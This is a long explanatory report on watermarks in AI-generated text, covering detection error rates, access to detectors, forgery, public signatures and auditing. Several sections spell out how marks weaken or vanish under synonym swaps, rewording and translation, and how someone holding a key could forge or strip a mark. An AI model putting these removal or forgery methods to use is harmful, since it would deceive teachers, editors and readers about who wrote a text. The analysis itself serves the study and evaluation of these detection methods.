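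A long translation by a model can carry a clear mark, because the model chooses all the words. The detector has no access to the original text, so it can't distinguish a translated essay from one that the model made up. The same problem applies to a summary, since the model chooses the wording but the facts may all come from a human author.

A marked passage may also be a quotation. If a student openly quotes a long reply from Claude in an essay about chatbots, the essay could trigger the detector even though the student wrote everything else.

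### Why no finding does not mean a person wrote it

The detector can miss a mark, and AI-written text may not have one that it can test for. Anthropic says text from Claude might have no detectable mark because it is very short, because it dates from before Anthropic started marking that model's output, or because someone has paraphrased it. AI-written text could also come from another company's model, which Anthropic's detector would not recognise.

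Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays come from a marked model, 100 come from unmarked models, and students wrote the other 800. A detector with the same rates as before would leave 20 of the marked essays unflagged, along with 99 from the unmarked models and 792 by students. About 13% of the 911 unflagged essays would be AI-written, compared with 20% of all the essays. A negative result therefore makes it somewhat less likely that a text is AI-written, but doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

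A negative result is more useful when someone already knows where the text came from. Anthropic gives some businesses access to its detector so they can check the marks on their own Claude output. If the detector finds no mark in a long, unedited reply from a supported model, the business has good reason to suspect that the marking failed.

### What a teacher or editor can do with a result

A teacher should treat a flag as a reason to look further. Useful evidence includes notes, earlier drafts and a conversation in which the student explains the argument. The teacher also needs to know what the course allows. If students may use AI to translate or polish their work, even a correct flag does not show that a student broke the rules.

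Running the detector again on the same essay adds no evidence, because the same text and key normally give the same score, but testing a different essay by the same student can add a lot. Suppose that ten of 1,000 students always submit marked text and the others never do. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 45% of the students flagged on one essay would be using the marked model. If a second essay by each student were also tested, about 98% of those flagged on both would be using it. The second figure assumes that errors on the two essays are independent, so the essays should not share long passages.

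An editor can ask the author of a flagged article how they used the model and judge the answer against the publication's rules. The editor has to check the facts whether or not the detector finds a mark.

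## What copying, editing and translation do to a mark

Suppose a chatbot writes a 300-word passage (about 400 tokens) on coastal erosion, in 20 sentences, and saves it as a Word document. The document carries four traces: a signed metadata label, look-alike spaces between some words, sentence lengths that follow a keyed odd-or-even pattern, and a keyed mark in the choice of words. The table shows what usually happens to each trace when someone handles the original document in one of eight ways.

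| Handling | Signed metadata | Look-alike spaces | Counting rule | Word-choice mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Lost | Usually kept | Kept | Kept |
| Conversion to plain text | Lost | Often kept | Kept | Kept |
| Screenshot, then retyping | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Excerpt | Lost | Kept in the excerpt | Weaker | Weaker |
| Mixing with human text | No longer matches | Kept in the marked part | Weaker | Weaker |
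| Light editing | No longer matches | Mostly kept | Depends on the edit | Weaker |
| Rewording | No longer matches | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Translation | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

### Copying and changes of format

Metadata is stored in the file, so copying the words does not copy it. OpenAI warns that uploading, downloading, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can also remove or damage it. Look-alike spaces are part of the text and are usually copied with it, although some programs replace them with ordinary spaces. Retyping the passage from a screenshot also replaces them.

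The word-choice mark depends only on the words and their order. The detector recomputes the keyed numbers from the text it receives, so copying and pasting, printing or retyping a passage does not affect the mark. A typing mistake counts as a small edit.

Copying formatted text can slightly weaken a mark. Chatbots often write hash signs and asterisks, which the chat window displays as headings and bold type. If copying removes these symbols, the detector receives slightly different tokens from the ones the model generated. The effect is small in ordinary prose but could matter in a reply made up mostly of short bullet points.

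### Excerpts and mixtures

An excerpt contains less evidence because it is shorter. OpenAI's figures for 200 and 400 tokens suggest that a 100-token paragraph would probably escape detection more than half the time.

The detector also can't score the first few tokens of an excerpt, because the tokens before them are missing. If the mark uses four preceding tokens, the detector can't score four tokens of a 200-token excerpt, but it can't score 20 of the 100 tokens in five separate 20-token quotations.

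The counting rule is less reliable on excerpts. If only ten sentences remain, a single sentence that doesn't fit the pattern hides the mark. The detector may also be unable to determine where in the pattern the excerpt begins.

Mixing human writing into the passage doesn't change the marked words, but it adds random scores to the total. If a detector tests the whole document at once and has a 92% chance of detecting the original passage, adding 400 human-written tokens lowers that chance to about 62%, according to a simple calculation. Adding 1,200 lowers it to about 32%.

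Any change to the document also breaks the match with its signed label, unless the editing program signs a new one. An unsigned label doesn't have to match the text, and 樊 points out that metadata of the kind China requires can stay in a file even after someone rewrites the text. The label could then describe words that are no longer there.

### What happens when someone changes a few words

OpenAI tested how its mark, textGrain, stands up to synonyms in passages of 400 tokens. Luis A. (2026), in *Tus textos de ChatGPT tendrán una huella invisible que podrán delatarte*, reports the results:

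| Words replaced by synonyms | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Changing 10% of the words in a 300-word passage means changing 30 words, or one or two per sentence. A careful copy editor could easily change that many, and the detector would then miss about a third of the marked passages. Luis A. cautions that the figures come from one evaluation and may not hold for other documents.

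Using find-and-replace to change one word throughout a 300-word passage would rarely alter more than 2% or 3% of it. Dolejš therefore exaggerates in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou*, joking that nobody should expect the mark to survive a person who can use find-and-replace in Word.

Still, each change does more damage than one might expect, because a word has two roles in the mark. It carries evidence of its own, and it also helps to determine the keyed numbers for the words after it. Take this sentence, and treat each word as one token:

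*The sea removes sand faster than rivers can replace it.*

Suppose the mark uses four preceding tokens and an editor changes "sand" to "sediment". This one edit removes the evidence from five words. "Sand" itself is gone, and the model chose the next four words, "faster", "than", "rivers" and "can", using numbers that the keyed function computed partly from "sand". The detector now computes those numbers from "sediment" and gets unrelated values, so the four words match only by chance. The next word, "replace", is unaffected because the four words before it are unchanged.

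In general, a score survives only if the token and all the preceding tokens used for it are unchanged. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random and the mark uses h preceding tokens, the share of scores that survive is

(1 − r)^(h+1)

| Preceding tokens used | Scores left after 10% of tokens change | Scores left after 25% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% |
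| 8 | 39% | 8% |

OpenAI's results fit this pattern fairly well. If all its passages offered the same amount of choice, the fall from 92% to 66% and then to 17% would mean that about 73% and then 37% of the evidence remained. These figures are close to those in the row for two preceding tokens, but the comparison is only a rough guide to how textGrain works, because synonyms mostly replace words where the model had a real choice, and those words carry the most evidence. One word can also be several tokens.

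The position of the edits also matters. When each score depends on a token and the four before it, changing 40 tokens in a row spoils 44 scores, but 40 changes spread through the passage can spoil 200. An editor who writes a new opening paragraph may therefore damage the mark less than one who changes a word or two in every sentence.

A swap like this one doesn't affect the counting rule. Adding "often" before "removes" breaks that sentence's match under the counting rule, but the word-choice mark loses only a few scores.

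### How many preceding tokens to use

The table supports using as few preceding tokens as possible, but short runs of words recur often, and the mark then repeats the same preferences. If the mark uses one preceding token, the keyed function returns the same numbers after every "the". With a particular key, those numbers might make "coast" more likely than "shore" after each "the" in the passage, and in other users' texts generated with the same key.

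This makes the writing more repetitive and leaves the detector less text to examine after it discards the repeats. An outsider who collected enough marked text could also learn the preferences, which would help them forge the mark.

Longer runs of preceding tokens recur less often. Sander and colleagues used three preceding tokens when they tested TextSeal and two competing marks. They consider repeats rare at that length or longer, although Meta's later tests found more of them in long reasoning. According to Raschka, Claude's mark uses four preceding words. If 10% of tokens changed, using four preceding tokens instead of one would reduce the share of scores that survive from 81% to 59%.

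Three or four seems a reasonable compromise for a chatbot that writes many kinds of text. Eight would make accidental repeats even rarer, but ordinary copy-editing would destroy most of the evidence.

A mark could compute each keyed number from the token's position in the text instead of from the preceding tokens. Replacing a token with a synonym would then affect only that token's score. But adding one word near the beginning would shift the position of every later token, the same problem that position-based sentence patterns have.

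Chen and colleagues had to deal with a similar shift in TTMark, which marks tokens in pairs. Suppose the model wrote these pairs:

*sea removes | sand faster | than rivers | can replace*

If someone inserts "often" after "sea", a simple detector divides the text into "sea often", "removes sand", "faster than" and so on, and none of the original pairs remains. The improved detector reads the text from left to right and can score two neighbouring tokens as a pair or skip a token for a fixed penalty. By skipping "sea", "often" and "removes", it recovers "sand faster" and the later pairs.

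The detector keeps the division with the best total score, then adjusts that total for the number of pairs in the whole text. This prevents it from getting a high score by keeping only a few pairs that score well by chance.

### Finding a marked passage in a longer document

Better detectors can't recover every weakened mark. Suppose the tokens that still carry the mark are scattered at random. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved limits which imply that detecting the mark in a text 100 times as long then takes at least about ten times as many of these tokens, even if the model had many plausible words to choose from throughout.

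A continuous marked passage is easier to find because a detector can test it separately from the surrounding text. Suppose a student pastes a 400-token passage into a 4,000-token essay. In the passage, 62% of the tokens match the key, compared with 50% in the rest of the essay.

The passage has 248 matches instead of the 200 expected by chance, which would happen in about one in a million unmarked passages. But the whole essay has about 2,048 matches instead of the expected 2,000. About 7% of unmarked essays would have that many, so a test of the whole essay would not detect the mark.

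TextSeal looks for such passages with windows of different lengths:

1. It starts with windows of 50 tokens and keeps doubling the length. It moves each window along the text by half its length at a time, which gives about 320 windows for this essay.
2. It adds up the scores in each window and calculates p-values for the most promising ones.
3. It compares three results: the test of the whole text, the best single window, and the best combination of several windows.
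4. It makes the p-value less impressive to allow for all the windows and methods it has tried.

If one window fits the student's passage exactly, its p-value is about one in a million. Multiplying that by the 320 windows and the three methods gives about 0.1%, which is still strong evidence. A window that only partly covers the passage would give a weaker result.

Sander and colleagues tested this by placing marked 400-token answers inside unmarked Wikipedia text. When they tested the whole document at once, they could no longer detect the mark at a 1% threshold once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. When they tested it in windows, the p-value stayed below one in 10,000 even at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the document was marked. They chose generation settings that made the mark stronger than usual, so detection would probably be worse on everyday text.

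Splitting up the marked passage makes it harder to find. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the window method could still detect the 400 marked tokens when they were in three pieces, but it performed worse when they were in five pieces of 80 tokens each. Each piece then held little evidence, and the method had to allow for far more combinations of windows.

Their paper also suggests that the method could find 800 marked tokens split into five pieces within a document of 100,000 tokens. That looks too optimistic. At the average score they assume, 800 marked tokens would give a p-value of about one in 20 million if the detector knew where to look. But there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose five of the roughly 8,000 windows, and after correcting for that many choices the result would not be significant.

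Once TextSeal has found a mark in a document, it can highlight the passages that probably carry it. This step uses a looser rule and doesn't correct for testing multiple windows, so the highlighting is less reliable than the finding that the document contains marked text.

### Rewording and translation

Rewording changes many words at once and often their order, so few tokens keep the same words before them. Rijo reports that textGrain's mark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that detection accuracy for Google's method, which Claude's mark is based on, also dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation.

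Translating a text into another language replaces nearly every token. Names and numbers may stay the same, but they carried almost no evidence of the mark because the model had little choice about them. Translating the text back into English doesn't restore the mark, because the translator chooses new words.

However, the new text may carry a different mark. If someone asks Claude to translate a passage by ChatGPT, OpenAI's mark will probably be gone, but Anthropic's detector could find Claude's mark in the translation.

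Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of its mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. It adds that it is debatable whether a text is still AI-generated once every word has been replaced. That doubt is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, since they had to work out how to express each idea, but less so if another AI model did, because the text would still be entirely machine-written.

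Some methods, such as SemStamp, tie the mark to the text's meaning. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* proposes SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text's keyed choices with a preference for certain meanings. Sander and colleagues accept that meaning-based marks can be more robust, but leave them out of their comparison because these marks need an extra model to analyse the text and are harder to deploy.

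Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's report on textGrain, also sees promise in marks based on the meaning or logical structure of a text. Li also mentioned to 樊 the possibility of combining the evidence from a mark with other statistical signs of AI writing. This might catch more reworded text, but it would bring back some of the false positives of style detectors.

Researchers have found that a determined person can remove current marks. They have also proved that no mark can resist every attempt at removal, assuming the person can judge the quality of a text and has a way to change it without making it worse.

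### Whether a fragile mark is still useful

Li told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful for now against people who copy AI text and spread it unchanged, and that it does little against careful rewording. This is a reasonable defence of marking, since many people paste in AI text without taking precautions, as the ICML reviews showed.

Marks may become less useful as more people learn about them, because anyone with a strong reason to hide their use of AI can easily ask another model to reword the text. A university that detected fewer marked essays each year could not tell whether students were using AI less or rewording its answers more. Some students would also weaken the mark unintentionally when improving a draft.

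A weakened mark can still provide evidence when many texts are tested together. Suppose a group of websites publishes 200 articles of 400 tokens each, all written by ChatGPT, and its editors replace a quarter of the words with synonyms. At OpenAI's detection rate of 17%, the detector would flag about 34 of the articles. If none were marked, it would flag about two, assuming a false positive rate of 1%. As long as the articles don't share long passages, an investigator would have strong evidence that many of them came from ChatGPT.

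## Who can run the test, and who could forge the mark

An investigator testing articles for ChatGPT's mark needs either OpenAI's secret key or access to a detector that uses it. Developers guard these keys because anyone who has one can create the mark as well as detect it. This makes it hard to let the public test a text without also letting people forge the mark.

### Why one key does both jobs

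A detector uses the key to look up how well each word in a text fits the pattern. Someone with the key can also look up words before writing them. In the weather sentence, the key might show that "overcast" fits and "gray" does not, so a writer could choose "overcast". After enough such choices, the detector would find the mark in text that no AI model had written.

The key also makes the mark easier to remove. Hof points out in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (2026) that someone with the key can work out the smallest set of changes that would hide the mark.

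A leaked key would therefore cast doubt on both positive and negative results, because someone could have used it to add the mark to a person's writing or remove it from the model's. Switching to a new key would protect only new text. The model's older text would still test positive under the old key, but so would a new forgery, and the wording wouldn't show when either was written. Investigators could rely only on copies they knew to be older than the leak, such as archived web pages.

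### Four ways to arrange access

A developer can keep the test to itself, run a detection service for others, give the key to a third party or publish the key.

| Arrangement | Who can test a text | Who could forge the mark with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | The developer |
| Detection service | Anyone the developer approves | The developer |
| Third party with a copy of the key | The developer, the third party and its users | The developer and the third party |
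| Published key | Everyone | Everyone |

A detection service lets users submit a text and get a result without seeing the key. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues raise two objections to this, one of which is privacy. A patient who wonders whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to an AI company. The Code of Practice requires detection services to delete submitted text, but the patient has to trust the service to do so.

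The other objection is a conflict of interest. If a court has to decide whether a company's model wrote a harmful text, the company should not be the only one able to run the test.

A third party, such as a regulator, could resolve the conflict of interest. But the key could then leak from two places instead of one, and an organisation that held the keys of many developers would be an attractive target for hackers. Patients would still have to hand over their text.

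Publishing the key would solve both problems but would make forgery easy. Fairoze and colleagues warn that an attacker could then put the mark into large amounts of text that no AI wrote, until nobody trusted the detector.

### Who can use the detectors now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run restricted detection services. Anthropic's is in what it calls a private preview, which organisations apply to join through an online form. Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible. Some businesses can also use it to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access but has not given a date.

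OpenAI decides case by case who may use its text detector, and OpenAI's statement on the EU rules says that access starts with researchers.

Google had a waiting list for its detector in August 2025, according to Puccetti. Google has published its marking code, but testing for Gemini's mark also requires a key that Google keeps private.

Mistral offered no detector when Puccetti surveyed the field in 2025, but it has since developed TextOrca. Google and Mistral have both signed the Code of Practice, so they have to give at least verified experts a way to test for their marks.

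The public can check other kinds of content more easily. Anthropic has a free tool that reads the signed labels on files made with Claude, and OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio for signs that its tools made them.

### The case for restricting access and the case against

OpenAI mainly argues that text marks are still unreliable and that people disagree about how to use them responsibly. This concern is reasonable, since a teacher unaware of false positives could do real harm with a public detector.

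Unlimited access would also help people evade the test, because they could keep editing a text until the detector no longer reported a mark. Puccetti makes a similar point about style detectors, which become easier to fool when anyone can query them repeatedly. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting how many texts each user can test per day. Reporting only whether the detector found a mark, as OpenAI does, also reveals less than a detailed score would.

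Critics reply that the people with the most at stake cannot check the evidence. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark. Suppose a university uses Anthropic's detector and accuses a student of submitting text written by Claude. The university is eligible for access as an educational organisation, but the student is not, and so cannot confirm that the university tested the right version of the essay or find out whether a quotation caused the result.

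Restricting access makes sense while the detectors are unreliable, but the critics are right that a university should not punish anyone based on a result the accused person can't examine. An independent researcher with access could repeat the test at the student's request, with and without the quoted passages. The developer would not have to reveal its key or open the detector to everyone.

### Forged marks

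A mark is forged if it appears in text that the developer's model did not write in that form. Someone might add the mark to human writing, or change what a marked text says while leaving the mark in place. Researchers have shown that outsiders can forge some marks without the key.

Forgery can harm developers and writers. If someone published dangerous medical advice that carried Claude's mark, readers might blame Anthropic, and Puccetti warns that developers could face legal consequences for such text. Someone with a grudge could also publish a journalist's article with a forged mark to make it look AI-written.

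Widespread forgery would make genuine marks less useful too. A student who had submitted ChatGPT's text could claim that somebody had planted the mark. Developers who use marks to filter their training data might throw away good human writing that carries a forged mark.

A very low p-value makes luck a poor explanation for a score, but it does not rule out forgery. The calculation assumes that nobody tried to imitate the mark, so it does not measure how likely forgery is.

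### Edits that change the meaning

A developer wants its mark to survive light editing, but then it can also survive an edit that reverses the meaning. Suppose Claude writes a 400-token leaflet about a painkiller that includes this sentence:

*Patients with kidney disease should not take this medicine.*

Suppose someone deletes "not" from a leaflet that Claude wrote and posts it online. If each token's mark depends on the four tokens before it, the detector loses about 1% of its evidence and will almost certainly give the same result. That result is correct, because Claude chose nearly all the words, but the leaflet now gives advice that Claude did not give.

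The detector can't treat "not" as more important than other words, because it only checks whether each token fits the key. A detector so strict that it failed to find the mark when one word was missing would catch a deleted "not", but it would also fail to find the mark after someone corrected a typo. Marks based on meaning don't necessarily help, because the software that compares sentences often treats a sentence and its opposite as similar.

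Puccetti points to Bileve, a 2024 design that combines a digital signature, which breaks when someone changes the text, with a coarser signal that can survive the change. If the detector finds only the coarser signal, the text probably came from the model but someone has since altered it. A reader of the altered leaflet would then have a reason to look for the original, although the detector could not show whether the edit was harmless.

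### Public detection with a digital signature

Public detection lets anyone test for a mark without being able to create it. Fairoze and colleagues do this with two keys instead of one. The developer signs text with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. Websites prove their identity to browsers in a similar way.

The developer's software puts the signature into the text as follows:

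1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
2. The software computes a hash of the passage, a short code that changes completely if anyone changes a single word. It signs the hash with the private key, which gives a string of ones and zeros.
3. It adds some spare bits for correcting errors. It then scrambles the string, using a second hash of the opening passage, so that the bits look random.
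4. The model writes a short block of tokens, and the software hashes the block to a single bit. If this matches the first bit of the string, the software keeps the block. If not, the model writes another.
5. The software repeats this for each remaining bit.

Suppose the next bit has to be 1. The model writes "the coast slowly", which hashes to 0, so the software rejects it. The model then writes "the shore gradually", which hashes to 1, and the software keeps it. As with an odd-or-even rule for sentences, each bit takes two drafts on average.

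To check a text, anyone can hash the opening passage, read one bit from each block, unscramble the bits and correct the errors. They then use the public key to check whether the result is a valid signature for that passage. They can do all this on their own computer, without the developer's help, which solves both the privacy problem and the conflict of interest.

The result is also much more certain than a statistical score. Ordinary writing will almost never contain a valid signature by accident, and nobody can compute one for a new passage without the private key. Fairoze and colleagues prove that any text that passes the test must share a long enough run of tokens with text the model wrote.

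This guarantee covers the signed passage but not necessarily the whole document. If a website adds a paragraph after it, the signature remains valid, so a good detector should show readers which words the signature covers.

The spare bits let the detector correct errors caused by predictable words. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the model can hardly avoid writing "Rex", even if that gives the wrong bit. The software accepts the wrong bit, and the detector can correct it later as long as the number of errors stays below a fixed limit.

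### What a signature costs in length and fragility

The signature needs a long text because each bit takes up a whole block. A signature made with Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is 512 bits long. At four tokens per block, it would fill 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, not counting the opening passage and the spare bits. The threshold in the Code of Practice is only 200 tokens, so such a signature would not fit in many of the texts that need a mark.

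Longer blocks give the model more ways to produce the right bit, so the wording can be more natural, but they also make the signed passage longer, which makes it easier to damage.

Damage from editing is the bigger problem. Changing one word in the opening passage changes its hash, which invalidates the signature. Replacing a later word may alter only one bit, which the spare bits might correct. But adding a word shifts the boundaries of all the later blocks, making about half of their bits wrong.

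Fairoze and colleagues therefore guarantee detection only if a long enough stretch of the text survives unchanged. By contrast, OpenAI's secret-key mark often survives when someone replaces 10% of the words. A public signature would suit a long report that people copy without editing, but it would rarely survive a student's revisions. Unlike signed metadata, it survives copying and pasting.

Public detection also means that the developer can't limit how often someone runs the test while trying to remove the mark.

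UPV, another design that Puccetti describes, uses one neural network to create the mark and another to detect it. The developer can publish the detecting network and keep the other secret. UPV's designers tested how hard the mark was to forge, but experiments give weaker assurance than a proof based on digital signatures, because someone may later find a better attack.

Puccetti concludes that public marks have so far been less robust than secret-key marks. Checking a text would also still require several tests, because each developer would have its own public key.

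### Signatures that tolerate some editing

An ordinary signature fails after any change to the signed text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes a signature that accepts text close to what the developer signed and rejects text far from everything the developer signed.

They measure closeness by the number of positions at which two texts differ. Take the earlier sentence about erosion:

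*The sea removes sand faster than rivers can replace it.*

Replacing "sand" with "sediment" changes one position out of ten. If the limit were two changed positions, a robust signature would still be valid. A completely new sentence would differ at nearly every position, and nobody could make the old signature valid for it.

The method replaces the ordinary hash, which does not show how similar two texts are, with a property-preserving hash. This hash is also much shorter than the text, but it keeps enough information to show whether two texts are close. The developer can sign it, and the checker can compare it with the hash of the edited text. Lin and colleagues prove that this can turn any standard digital signature into a robust one.

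Their mark has a second safeguard, which they call recoverability. Whenever the detector finds the mark, it also identifies the original version of the text. If someone changed "never" to "always" in the painkiller leaflet, a robust signature would still be valid because the two versions would differ at only one position. A reader could see the change by comparing the edited leaflet with the original.

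However, the guarantee covers only replaced words. If someone inserts "often" after "sea" in the sentence about erosion, every later word moves by one place, and the first ten words of the new version differ from the original at eight positions. Editors routinely add and delete words, so a practical version would also need to tolerate those changes.

### Marks that the person checking helps to create

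Someone testing a text can sometimes influence the prompt that produced it. For example, a moderator who suspects that an account is a bot can send it a message, which becomes part of the model's prompt if a language model runs the account.

Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, use this to agree on a new key with the developer for each test. Their main design works roughly like this:

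1. The moderator chooses a secret number and computes a public value from it. Software hides this value in the wording of an ordinary-looking message.
2. The bot passes the message to the language model.
3. The developer's software finds the hidden value and combines it with the developer's own secret number to produce a key. It uses this key to mark the reply.
4. The moderator combines their secret number with the developer's public value, which gives the same key, and tests the reply.

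The moderator and the developer get the same key through a method called Diffie–Hellman. In a toy version, they agree to take powers of 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. The moderator's secret number is 6, so the public value is the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The developer's secret number is 15, which gives a public value of 19. The moderator then computes the remainder of 19⁶ and the developer computes the remainder of 8¹⁵. Both get 2, which is the key. Brimhall and colleagues use a version based on elliptic curves, with numbers so large that an outsider can't work out the key from the public values.

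The message and the reply look like ordinary text to anyone else. A stolen key would also affect only one conversation, while a developer's main key may cover millions of texts.

Interactive marks can't help someone who finds a suspicious article online, because that person didn't put a hidden value in the prompt that produced it. A teacher could hide a value in an essay question, but a student who rewrote the question before pasting it into a chatbot might destroy the value. ICML's organisers also relied on controlling part of the prompt when they looked for AI-written reviews, but they didn't need the developers' help.

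The moderator also ends up with the same key as the developer, and could have used it to write the marked reply themselves. The test can therefore convince the moderator, but it is weak evidence for anyone else. It is better suited to deciding whether to block an account than to proving a case against a student.

### What the European Commission's study found

In a study for the European Commission, Puccetti concludes that no existing method is both robust to editing and hard to forge. The Commission ordered this study, along with one on audio and one on images and video, to help with drafting the Code of Practice (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026).

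Puccetti rated five kinds of method on scales with five levels. The table converts these levels to numbers, with 5 as the best.

| Method | Resistance to editing | Difficulty of learning the mark | Ease of use across developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mark in the model's weights | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed metadata | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Logs | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Style detector | 3 | 3 | 4 |

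Signed metadata most clearly shows the conflict between preventing forgery and preventing removal, because it is the hardest mark to forge and the easiest to break. Adding a hidden mark helps only partly, because someone could remove the metadata and then change the text's meaning without removing the hidden mark.

Logs come closest to meeting both aims. A search for similar text would still match the altered leaflet to Claude's original, but the developer could then compare the two versions. The main obstacle remains the need to store every user's output.

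These ratings are one expert's judgement, and Puccetti finished the study in January 2026, before OpenAI and Mistral had published their designs. A score of 3 for resistance to editing means that detection gets worse only after someone changes a moderate number of words. That score looks too high for OpenAI's mark, which became much weaker when 10% of the words changed.

Puccetti also describes robustness and resistance to forgery as inherently opposed. Work by Lin and colleagues, which appeared a month after Puccetti finished, suggests this is too strong. A mark can tolerate some changes and still prevent people from forging it in completely different text. But the two goals still conflict for small edits that change the meaning, because any mark that tolerates small edits will tolerate some that change the meaning.

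### One place to check, or several

It can be hard to find the right detector. Hof imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each marking its output with its own key. A reader would have to send a suspicious post to 100 detectors. Hof thinks the real number of companies running open models is probably in the hundreds.

Puccetti proposes a centralized verifier, a single website backed by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text, and the website would first check for signed metadata. If it found a valid label, it would show the user its contents. Otherwise it would send the text to every participating developer, and each would run its own detector and return a result. The developers could keep their keys secret because the website would only pass on queries and answers.

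Joining would be voluntary. To encourage developers to take part, the authority could assure them that their systems met the requirements of Article 50(2). It would also set common technical standards.

At a workshop in September 2025, participants told the Commission that a single set of standards might demand too much of developers. Puccetti therefore also describes a decentralized verifier, in which an authority would decide which organisations to trust and each of them would build and maintain its own website.

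| | Centralized verifier | Decentralized verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | One trusted authority | Several approved organisations |
| Standards for developers | One common set | Fewer shared requirements |
| Where users go | One website | Several, each perhaps covering only some developers |

The centralized version would be better for users, because they would not need to know which website covered which developer. The decentralized version might attract more developers. Both would make the privacy problem worse, since a patient who submitted a medical summary could end up sending it to every AI company in the scheme.

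Both versions need developers to cooperate, because a verifier has no keys of its own. If Google did not take part, for example, the website could not test for Gemini's mark. The developers that did join would have to accept queries in a common format and agree on who could send them. The Code of Practice requires signatories to make their detectors work together, but it does not bind companies that have not signed.

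They would also have to agree on a false positive rate, because false alarms add up. If 100 detectors each had a rate of 1% and their errors were independent, at least one would flag an unmarked text about 63% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.01% for each detector. At that rate, SynthID-Text would have missed between 28% and 50% of the marked texts in the test by Chen and colleagues. A verifier could miss fewer marked texts by letting users choose which developers to check, but this would help only users who already suspected where the text came from.

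## How an outsider can audit a developer's mark

A website that forwards texts to every developer's detector would still depend on the developers to give correct answers. Developers make four main claims about their marks: that the mark is in all the output they say it covers, that the false positive rate is as stated, that marking does not make the text worse, and that the mark does not identify the user. How much of this an auditor can check depends on the kind of access they have.

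| Claim | Model's replies only | Detection service | Key and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All covered output carries the mark | Sometimes a hint | Yes, for the replies tested | Yes, with exact scores |
| The false positive rate is as stated | No | Yes, if there are enough texts | Yes, and in more detail |
| Quality is unaffected | Only if users can switch the mark off | No more than with replies only | The method, but not readers' opinions |
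| No user can be identified | No | No | Only in part |

### Why a well-hidden mark is hard to confirm

In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined what it means for a mark to be undetectable. Their definition works like a game. A tester without the key gets access to a model and has to say whether it is marked. The tester can send any prompts, choose each one after reading the earlier replies, and use any test that a computer can run in a reasonable time. The mark is undetectable if, for every such tester, the difference

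|P(tester answers "marked" if the mark is on) − P(tester answers "marked" if it is off)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows. With a long key, the tester can hardly do better than guess.

This would mean the mark does not make the text worse in any way a computer could measure, because the tester could use any such measurement to win the game.

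But an auditor who has only the model's replies is in the same position as the tester. If a company announced an undetectable mark and never switched it on, no test of its replies would expose this. The auditor also couldn't find out what the mark encodes, because a mark with no message and a mark containing an account number would both look like unmarked text.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir's design waits until the model has written a stretch of text with plenty of entropy, then feeds the whole stretch into the keyed function. Such a stretch almost never recurs, so the function almost never returns the same numbers twice. Marks that use only a few preceding tokens are easier to notice because, under a given key, they change the model's preferences in the same way whenever those tokens recur. This is true even of distortion-free marks.

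An auditor can look for such changes if customers can turn the mark on and off, as they can in OpenAI's API. In the simplified example with "warm" and "cold", sending the same prompt 1,000 times with the mark off would give "warm" about 500 times. With the mark on, it would give "warm" about 700 or 300 times, depending on the key, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

Mistral's Keyrings would be harder to notice because its keys partly cancel out. With 64 keyrings of one key each, two words that are equally likely without the mark would typically split about 56 to 44 with it. The auditor would need around 1,200 requests with the mark on and 1,200 with it off to see a clear difference.

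Claude has no such switch. An auditor could instead get it to write the same four words after many different openings, record which word came next, and then repeat the test with one of the four words replaced by a close synonym. An unmarked model's preferences for the next word should usually change only a little. A marked model's preferences might jump, because a keyed function would return unrelated numbers after the swap. Several such jumps would suggest some kind of mark, but they wouldn't show that Anthropic's detector can find it.

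### Checking that the mark is in all covered output

An auditor with access to a detection service can collect long replies in ordinary prose from a product and test them for the mark. If the detector finds no mark in several of them, the product probably isn't marking its text.

The auditor should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to the audit. Otherwise, the developer could switch on the mark just for the auditor.

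Settings matter too. According to Anthropic, changing any of three settings can make the mark unreliable in six older Claude models:

- Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens.
- Top-k limits the draw to the k highest-scoring tokens.
- Top-p limits the draw to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

Anthropic does not explain why these settings affect the mark, but low values of all three reduce the entropy that a mark needs. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability before the software rescales them to add up to one. In the weather sentence, the probability of "gray" rises from 50% to 68%, and the entropy falls from 1.65 bits to 1.17. An audit that used only the default settings would miss any failure caused by low values, and companies that build products on Claude often change these settings.

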